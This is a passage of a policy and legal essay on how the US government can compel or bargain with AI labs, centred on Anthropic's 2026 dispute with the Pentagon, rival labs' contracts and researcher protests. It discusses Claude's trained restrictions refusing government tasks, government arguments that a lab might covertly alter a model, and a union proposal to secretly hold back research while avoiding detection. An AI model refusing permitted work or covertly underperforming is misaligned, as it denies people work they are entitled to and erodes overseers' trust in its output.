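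A president who seized an AI lab by decree would face a similar objection. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A lab's lawyers would argue that Congress had deliberately withdrawn the power the president was claiming. A narrower power remains in the Military Selective Service Act, which lets the president order goods that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces, and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. Lawmakers had factories in mind, and a general-purpose model probably would not qualify.

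The timing of a court ruling matters as much as its outcome. The steel case went from seizure to Supreme Court decision in less than eight weeks, which is very fast for a lawsuit, and a court could then return the mills in working order. With model weights, officials could make copies in hours and study or retrain them long before a final judgment. A judge could order the government to delete its copies, but its engineers would still know what they had learned from them. A lab that intends to rely on the courts therefore needs a restraining order before the transfer.

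### Exclusion and secrecy

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. Two statutes are relevant. The Pentagon's, 10 U.S.C. 3252 (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*), lets the secretary of defense or the head of a military service exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, or tell a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor on them. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. If the official also restricts disclosure of the reasons, the statute bars review in federal court.

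The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, applies across the government. Agency heads must make similar written findings. Except in urgent cases, they must first notify the supplier and consider its response. The supplier can then seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Hegseth invoked the Pentagon's power against Anthropic in February 2026 and declared that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that this went well beyond the statute, which covers the government's own purchasing and not private commerce. They point out that Congress had to pass a separate law to impose comparable restrictions involving the Chinese company Huawei. They also read "adversary" to mean someone with hostile intent, not a supplier with unwelcome contract terms.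 They argue that the bar on judicial review would not protect an unlawful designation, because a company could still argue that the official had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

The harm to a lab depends on which reading prevails. Losing Pentagon contracts would hurt a company with a large commercial business, but the company would survive. Being cut off from every military contractor could put Anthropic out of business, because Amazon and Google are both contractors and supply its computing power. Either way, the government loses access to the lab's model, so threatening a designation is partly a bluff unless officials can replace the lab.

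Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies can review patent applications. If they judge that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and issues a secrecy order, which requires the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it, and it can last longer during a war or national emergency. An inventor who violates the order can lose the patent rights and go to prison. The inventor can claim compensation for damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention.

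These orders would have a limited effect on AI labs, which can keep a training method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. If an order did apply, it could stop a researcher from publishing the work or taking it to a foreign partner, but it would not make the researcher explain how to use it.

### What compulsion delivers badly

The government can take weights, chips, data centers and patents much more easily than it can force people to work. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect let prosecutors jail workers for quitting after taking an advance on their wages. Courts also generally refuse to order people to perform personal services, even when a contract requires it.

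The main exception is military service. The Supreme Court upheld the draft in 1918, and Congress passed a special draft for doctors in 1950, so a draft of AI researchers is conceivable. But the president's authority to draft people lapsed in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. The current registration system leaves out women and people on temporary work visas, so a draft based on it would miss many of the researchers the government wanted.

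Even if staff stayed, an order could more easily make them come to work than make them try their hardest. A manager can see whether a data center is running, but not whether a researcher has kept back a promising idea or spent only an hour on a problem that needed a week. When Truman seized the steel mills, the secretary of commerce asked the companies' presidents to keep running them. Steelmaking was a known process, and officials could measure its output in tons. The government would have no comparable way to measure compliance with an order to discover a better training method.

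The state would also struggle to obtain tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people have never fully written down. The sociologist Harry Collins found in the 1970s that none of the laboratories he studied had built a new type of laser from published papers alone. The successful ones had all been in contact with people who already knew how. When the US government tried in the 2000s to make Fogbank again, a secret material used in its own nuclear warheads, it found that it had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the experts had retired or left.

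AI labs probably depend less on tacit knowledge than warhead factories did, since their code, data and experiment logs are already digital. A seized model might also explain the code and do some of the research. As models get better at AI research, seizing the weights would give the state more of the lab's labor. For now, it is hard to replace the people who decide which experiments to run and work out why a training run has failed.

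### Who keeps leverage against compulsion

In the example above, successful compulsion was worth 90 to the state and willing cooperation was worth 100. The difference of 10 is the value of the willing work that the state cannot secure by order. If so many people left that a seized lab was worth only 75, the difference would rise to 25. The staff hold most of this leverage, but only as a group, because the state can usually do without any one person. A company that owns the weights but could not persuade its researchers to leave with it would have little to bargain with beyond the threat of a lawsuit.

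Allied governments also keep much of their leverage, because the Defense Production Act does not let a president commandeer a factory in Taiwan or the Netherlands. The US government can threaten foreign suppliers with export controls and tariffs, but it can't order their governments to cooperate.

Congress has more leverage over a president who tries to take control of AI labs without their consent. A president can sign a voluntary contract with a lab under existing law, but would probably need new legislation to requisition the company or draft its researchers. Congress would also have to renew the Defense Production Act for the president to keep issuing new orders under it.

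## AI companies: the Anthropic dispute and what firms can withhold

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of an AI company asking the US government to accept limits in return for its cooperation. The lawsuits it filed in March 2026 put much of the negotiation on the public record, including emails between the two chief negotiators.

### From a $200 million agreement to a federal ban

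US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, versions for national security work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million for Anthropic to help it adopt AI. Relations were good at the time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Pentagon officials had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and government customers praised Claude.

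Claude Gov came with fewer restrictions than the commercial version. Agencies could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike on its own.

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that AI enabled kinds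 of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

On January 9 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have broken a rule that applied to every AI contractor.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He did not claim the models were insecure. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or he might use the Defense Production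 Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other dependent agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

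Michael wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about doing business with it, and one partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a rival's model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

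### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. It challenged the designation under the Pentagon's own procurement statute in a federal district court in California. The second case concerned a different designation, under a law that covers the whole government, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

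In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. A company keeps its right to criticize the government while negotiating a contract. The same limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

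The government replied that Anthropic's refusal to sign would have brought the same result even if the company had kept quiet. Lin did not accept this, partly because the government's lawyers had also argued in their filings that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If the government feared that, signing would not have prevented the result.

Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they had threatened to compel Anthropic's services a few days before the designation and had nearly agreed a contract with it the day after. Lin read the statute as covering an adversary's covert attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors' private business with Anthropic, as Endrias and Rozenshtein had argued in the spring. Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond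 beforehand, which violated due process. Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The appeals court took a different view from early on, refusing in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing military procurement during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

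The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rests partly on the wording of the government-wide statute, which covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for good motives or bad. On that reading, even a well-meaning supplier can be a supply chain risk if it trains a model to refuse certain tasks.

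The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. A recent dispute about Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work as intended. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also considered it enough to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond soon after the decision.

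Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing in text quoted by CCIA that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. Under the majority's reading, she argued, a contractor is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. If she is right about the ruling, a company can give the government legal grounds to exclude it just by insisting on a safety condition.

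The two courts applied different statutes, but they also judged the same events differently. Lin examined one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had apparently questioned a use of Claude to a Pentagon software supplier, and Amodei had then assured officials that the company did not object. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" during the appeal argument in May. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

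Lin's evidence about motive is hard to explain away, especially the email of March 4. The majority's argument about reliability is stronger, since an army can reasonably avoid a model that might refuse an order. But ordinary purchasing rules already let the Pentagon avoid such a model without declaring its supplier a security risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. As of November 20, the petition was still pending and the two sides had announced no settlement. Morse (2026), in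 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the petition because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it. The California ruling protects Anthropic's other federal business and its private dealings with contractors. Neither court could impose the two limits Anthropic had asked for, because a judge cannot make the Pentagon sign a contract.

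### What the other companies signed

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. The Pentagon had made similar agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with OpenAI, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025. OpenAI announced a new deal for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

According to its published account, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but got some limits written into the contract. The Pentagon would not use the models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control, or to make other high-stakes decisions that needed a person's approval. The models would run only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI controlled and security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. After public criticism, the company added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo that a news site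 published, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

xAI had reportedly accepted the any-lawful-use standard a few days before the ban, with no exceptions that it made public. Google reached a classified agreement in April. According to press reports, it allowed any lawful government purpose and stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also reportedly gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. The companies have not published their full contracts, so these descriptions could be incomplete.

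OpenAI and Anthropic made nearly opposite choices. OpenAI's weapons clause mostly repeats existing rules, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons. But if OpenAI's filters work as the company describes, it might be able to detect and block a forbidden use. Anthropic held out for firmer wording and had no such control. Oddly, the Pentagon accepted live controls from OpenAI while telling a court that Anthropic was dangerous because it might interfere with its own model.

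### Testing the bargaining model

Anthropic's defeat at the Pentagon broadly fits the prediction that close substitutes weaken a lab. But the Pentagon did not behave as if Claude were easy to replace. It gave itself six months to remove the model, and Michael kept negotiating after the announcement. By most accounts, Claude was then the only leading model in regular use on the Pentagon's classified networks. Hegseth's threat to exclude Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon could do without the company, but his threat to commandeer it suggested the opposite.

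Talks could fail even if both sides had some reason to agree. Suppose unrestricted cooperation from Anthropic would be worth 100 to the Pentagon, the other vendors would give it 95, and punishing Anthropic would reduce that by 2. If Anthropic refuses, the Pentagon is left with 93, so it should accept any condition that would lose it up to 7. Suppose also that Anthropic would lose 40 by giving up both limits and 30 if the Pentagon punished it. Anthropic would then sign only for a condition worth at least 10 to it. If, as before, the company gains from each condition exactly what the state loses, no condition is acceptable to both.

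It is puzzling that the Pentagon would have seen the limits as a significant burden, since it had worked under them for two years and its spokesman said it had no interest in either forbidden use. Officials were probably thinking about every other AI contract too. If Anthropic had kept its limits, OpenAI and Google could have asked for the same, and Hegseth would have had to explain why his new rule had an exception. A public punishment could also be worthwhile for the Pentagon because it would make other suppliers more cautious. Lin similarly noted that a public example works by deterring other people.

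Publicity may also have hurt Anthropic. Lin found that officials had negotiated courteously in private, and come close to a deal, while campaigning publicly to punish the company. Lin wrote that the record plausibly supports the view that they would have quietly made a deal once the punishment was over. A quieter company might therefore have kept some version of its limits. But officials could easily have withdrawn a secret concession later, since nobody outside would have known about it.

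The March court injunction reduced the harm Anthropic would suffer by refusing to sign, but it also widened the gap between the two sides. If it cut the company's loss from punishment from 30 to 10 in the example, Anthropic would sign only for a condition worth at least 30.

### How Mythos changed Anthropic's position

On April 7, less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced a project to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no charge to national security customers.

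Ten days later Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials. News reports in the court record said that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so part of the Pentagon was reportedly adopting the model while the Pentagon's lawyers defended Anthropic's exclusion.

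Mythos increased what the government stood to lose, because rivals' models were no longer such close substitutes. In the earlier example, if the value of Anthropic's cooperation rises from 100 to 115 and nothing else changes, the Pentagon should now accept a condition that lowers its payoff by up to 22. Anthropic still needs at least 10, so a deal becomes possible, and an equal split of the gains would set the condition at 16. But if the injunction has already raised Anthropic's minimum to 30, there is still no deal.

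Because of Mythos, officials who had cut Anthropic off started talking to it again, and Lin cited those talks as evidence that the government did not believe its own warnings about sabotage. But there is no public sign that the government accepted a safety condition in return for Mythos, and the Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit in September.

Part of the reason may be that the agencies eager for Mythos were not the officials who had rejected Anthropic's limits. The White House could have overruled Hegseth, but that would have meant also reversing Trump's order. Anthropic had also offered much of its help for free, which showed how useful the model was but left the company with less to trade. And a threat to withhold a defensive cybersecurity tool would have been hard to believe from a company that cares about safety, because carrying it out would leave hospitals and power grids exposed.

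### A limit the company could not enforce

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits once Claude Gov was on the Pentagon's systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see users' prompts, and it could not change a deployed model or shut it down. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything.

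These facts helped Anthropic in court, because a company that can't reach its model can't sabotage it during a battle. They also show how weak the safety condition was. Suppose the Pentagon would lose 40 in cooperation and other penalties if Anthropic discovered a breach. With only a 5% chance of discovery, officials would expect to lose 2.

The clause had some value. Pentagon lawyers would have had to approve or ignore a forbidden program, and an employee who leaked it could have cited a written promise. But Anthropic would have been relying on someone inside the government to speak up.

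A better condition could have required the Pentagon to show the risk scores to an inspector general with technical staff. Someone outside the chain of command could then have looked for signs of mass surveillance without giving Anthropic a view of military operations. Officials might have accepted this more readily than oversight by a supplier, and it might have protected Americans better than the wording the two sides spent months arguing about.

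A company can also enforce a limit through training, because a model that has learned to refuse a task still refuses it on a classified network. How far this applied to Claude Gov is a matter of some dispute. Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* that Anthropic would have had to create new models to give the Pentagon what it wanted, because its training method builds values into Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority also emphasized Claude's trained restrictions, but it drew the opposite conclusion about who should win. If Özden is right, the Pentagon needed Anthropic to build new models as well as agree to new terms, which gave the company more leverage than a purely contractual limit would have.

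Trained refusals are imprecise, however. A model often cannot distinguish foreign intelligence from data about Americans, and soldiers would be right to worry that it might refuse at the wrong moment. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it, so they could reject one that refused too much.

### What a company can withhold or offer

A company gets almost no leverage from a model that already runs on government computers, but it can withhold the replacement. Claude models cannot be updated like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon has to test and approve it. If a company stopped supplying new models, the government's model would fall further behind every month, and this would matter sooner if AI improved faster.

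A new ability is most valuable when no rival has it. A lab that wants a safety condition should therefore ask before it hands over a model like Mythos, while officials still have no alternative. The lab would do better to ask for something those officials can grant, such as a reporting channel to an inspector general for every agency that uses the model.

Engineers are valuable because a model has to fit into an agency's databases, security rules and daily work. Much of the 2025 agreement paid for this kind of help. Trump seems to have recognized its importance, since he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered a smooth handover. This gave up some leverage, but an abrupt withdrawal during military operations would have endangered troops and made the accusation of sabotage much more believable.

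Companies also know where their own models fail and how attackers might misuse them, which outsiders would take months to find out. Officials can demand some of this information by law, but they have trouble knowing what to ask for. A lab could offer frank briefings, early warnings and help with safety tests if the government also reported serious failures in its own use of the models. This is one of the more promising trades because officials already want early warning.

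Companies could also offer shares while Washington lacks a legal way to take them. A company that gave the government a 5% stake could attach a condition, such as an independent safety board for any state project that used its models. The company would lose this leverage once it transferred the shares, so it would want the board in place first.

Refusing to sell at all is the most drastic choice. It keeps the company out of something it opposes and may persuade the public that the danger is serious, but it doesn't limit what the government does with other companies' models. After February 27, whether the government could use AI in the two ways Anthropic had ruled out depended more on the wording of competitors' contracts than on the wording of Anthropic's.

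### Why companies cannot easily act together

If OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth could not have pointed to other vendors. He would have had to accept the limits, use weaker models or try to compel all four companies at once. But the companies would have run a serious antitrust risk by acting together.

The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to sell to a customer only on shared terms is a classic example. The closest precedent is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About a hundred lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within weeks. The Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal, even though the lawyers had a sympathetic cause and were trying to change government policy.

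AI labs could argue that they wanted safety, not higher prices, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The labs might do better with *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), which protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court distinguished that boycott from one by lawyers seeking higher fees, because the lawyers stood to gain financially. Labs that asked for no extra money would have a stronger claim to protection than the lawyers, although each lab would still benefit from knowing that its rivals could not undercut it.

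The Justice Department would decide whether to bring a federal case, and it answers to the president whose bargaining position the labs had weakened. Private customers could also sue for triple damages. Few general counsels would advise taking that risk to win a contract clause.

Companies can still lawfully support one another. They can lobby Congress together for a statute that sets the same limits for every supplier. They can file briefs, as several technology trade associations did for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Each lab can also independently set and publish its own limits, because similar behavior is not illegal unless the companies have agreed on it. If three labs had separately announced before January 2026 that they would not support mass surveillance of Americans, Hegseth would have faced something close to a joint position.

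When companies decide independently, though, a shared position can easily break down, and OpenAI made its deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Congress could allow the companies to coordinate on safety terms, and the Defense Production Act already gives some protection to voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. But officials are unlikely to sponsor an agreement meant to make them accept conditions.

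### Whether unelected firms should limit an elected government

Hegseth's main complaint was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. If a company can forbid one lawful use of its model, another company with different politics could forbid the defense of a particular ally, or allow a use only under a president it liked. Generals also need to know before a war starts that their equipment will work.

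This objection is serious, and it would apply even if Anthropic's two limits were wise. The usual reply is that declining to sell something is not the same as governing. The government kept every power it had before, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it find another supplier.

That reply is convincing when there are several good suppliers, but less so when there is only one. If only one lab had a model that determined who won wars, its refusal would amount to a veto, even if the lab didn't intend one. A company's claim to be an ordinary supplier therefore weakens as its leverage grows. Anyone who hopes that labs will win strong safety conditions has to accept some of this problem.

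Anthropic had a better argument for limiting autonomous weapons than for limiting surveillance. It knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, so its warning about autonomous weapons resembles a manufacturer's warning that a part will break under heavy load. That warning would stop applying if the model became reliable enough. But Claude might be very good at surveillance, and there Anthropic was making a political judgment that the law had fallen behind the technology. Many Americans may agree, but legislators would normally fix that by passing a new law.

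Another reply is based on free speech. Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropic v. Department of War* that a company's choices about how to design its models are expression protected by the Constitution. That would protect a company's right to refuse, but it would not show that the company's limits were good for the country or that the government had to buy from it.

The elected government had also agreed to the limits, since the same administration signed the July 2025 agreement while both restrictions were in force. A state that accepts a contract term is exercising its authority, and it can refuse the term when the contract ends. The objection is stronger against terms that give a company continuing power over public decisions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company for permission when they needed an exception to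 one of the limits. Even someone who supports the limits might not want an executive deciding during a crisis whether to waive them.

Companies can avoid much of the objection by asking for conditions that give power to public bodies rather than to themselves. If a lab demands that an inspector general review the Pentagon's use of its model and report to Congress, elected representatives learn more and the lab gains no say over military operations. A statute would have an even stronger claim to legitimacy, because legislators could debate the limits and voters could punish them for the result.

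## Researchers: refusing, resigning and organising

Most of what a company can withhold from a government comes from researchers who could leave. A government could seize a lab's model weights but not its researchers' skill, although the lab can replace almost any one of them.

In the running example, a lab's willing cooperation is worth 100 to the state. One resignation might lower that to 99.99, because colleagues would soon cover the work. If 300 people resigned together, including those who run the largest training jobs, it might fall to 75. Acting together would give the 300 leverage of 25, compared with a total of about 3 if they acted one at a time.

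Acting together is hard because everyone who wants the condition benefits if it is won, including those who took no risk. A researcher who cares only about results should join a threat to resign if p × g > c, where p is the chance that their joining decides the outcome, g is what the condition is worth to them, and c is what they expect to lose by joining. If p is 1%, the condition must be worth more than 100 times the expected loss. Organisers can raise p by recruiting people the lab cannot replace, or lower c by finding other jobs for the staff. The formula leaves out conscience, which probably explains most individual resignations in this field.

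### Project Maven and the OpenAI revolt

In 2018 Google was working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and a dozen resigned (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). Google decided not to renew the contract. But it kept working on Maven until March 2019 and did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts (The Intercept, 2018).

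The Pentagon kept the program. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The protest also led Google to publish principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, which management could do without asking staff because the pledge was only company policy.

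OpenAI's employees won much faster in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday, and by the end of Monday 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive within a week.

The staff risked very little by joining that threat. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Many also stood to lose money if Altman stayed out, because a planned sale of employee shares was likely to collapse. With 97% of the staff ready to leave, the directors faced losing nearly the whole company, and they could prevent that by reversing a single decision.

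The staff used this power to restore a chief executive and force out most of the directors who had dismissed him, even though the board's formal duty was to a mission of benefiting humanity. They did not use it to win a safety condition, which suggests that researchers with leverage may want something quite different from safety.

### The letters of 2026

In late February 2026, as Anthropic's deadline approached, nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 from Google published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", according to The Decoder. They urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. By March 10 the letter had nearly 900 signatures. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

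In April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google signed a classified agreement anyway.

Protest had slightly more effect at OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and reopened parts of it, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI then added the clause on domestic surveillance, though pressure from customers may have mattered more than pressure from staff.

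The 2026 letters lacked nearly everything that had made the 2023 threat work. Their signers made requests but did not collectively threaten to leave, and no rival had offered to hire them all. Google's parent, Alphabet, has about 190,000 employees, so the 600 signers were roughly 0.3% of the workforce, though a larger share of the people who build its models. Pichai also had to consider what the government had just done to Anthropic. OpenAI's board could have lost the company in 2023 by standing firm, but Google's leaders probably thought giving in to their staff was riskier than refusing.

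Organizing had also become harder. An engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened the staff. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them. Since OpenAI and xAI had already signed, a refusal by Google would have denied the Pentagon much less than it might have in January.

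*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by a research scientist who helped to lead the campaign, is the most detailed account of it. Turner guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because a few hard-to-replace people drive the work of AI teams. He therefore concentrated on Dean, whose p in the formula above was close to 1, and gathered about 250 signatures on a private petition to show that colleagues would support him.

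Turner avoided relying on a larger group of senior staff because management could break it up by paying members to stay. If Google offered the most senior members $15 million each and a few accepted, the others would stop believing that their own resignations could change anything.

Turner also wrote 25 pages of terms for Google to adopt. They proposed a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, that would advise on contracts and could delay a deal by at most ten days. If management overrode the body, all AI staff would be told in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sent Turner to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and that he probably did not try. Dean left Google that summer but has given no public sign that the Pentagon was the reason.

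The protests worried the Pentagon. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report from March in which a former official said that the brief had reminded decision-makers of 2018, and that some feared Google would back out again. By itself, this worry weakened Google's bargaining position, because a supplier that may back out is worth less to the state. Staff unrest helps a company bargain only if the company can tell officials that a particular condition would keep its people at work. Nothing in the reported terms suggests that Google's leaders tried this.

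One later resignation won a concession from Google. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, used up her sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She resigned in October and criticized the company publicly, despite a lifelong non-disparagement clause in her contract. Within weeks, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former workers who criticized it, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. Freedom to speak after leaving is a modest safety condition, since former employees are one of the few sources from which outsiders can learn of a broken promise. Google also gave up very little by agreeing to it, which may be why one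 person could win this concession.

### The union at Google DeepMind

Other DeepMind staff in London tried to organise permanently. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a bid for union recognition. The union members wanted Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

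Their most unusual idea was the "research strike". Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* quotes a *Guardian* report that staff would hold back work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly, but keep making minor updates to avoid detection. The tactic relies on research effort being hard for managers to measure. But a secret slowdown is a poor way to bargain, because managers cannot respond with concessions to something they haven't noticed. If the union announces the slowdown, managers will start looking for it. It would probably also breach the researchers' contracts, while an open strike after a lawful ballot would give them much better protection.

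On May 19 Google rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The talks went badly. On November 12 the Communication Workers Union and Unite, another union, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

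Union recognition would cover about 1,200 people, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). DeepMind argues that even then it would only have to negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports this, since the compulsory procedure covers pay, hours and holidays. The union would have to offer to ease pressure on those subjects in return for a voluntary agreement on ethics. An individual right to refuse work on ethical grounds looks like the easiest demand to win because it resembles an ordinary term of employment. Objectors would not have to act against their conscience, but Google could give the work to somebody else.

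American researchers would find it harder to organise than London staff. Only 1.3% of workers in US professional and technical services belong to a union, and employers who illegally fire organisers face very weak penalties, according to IPS Journal. A US government order also wouldn't bind London staff, but a US government project might leave them out.

### Scientists inside the Manhattan Project

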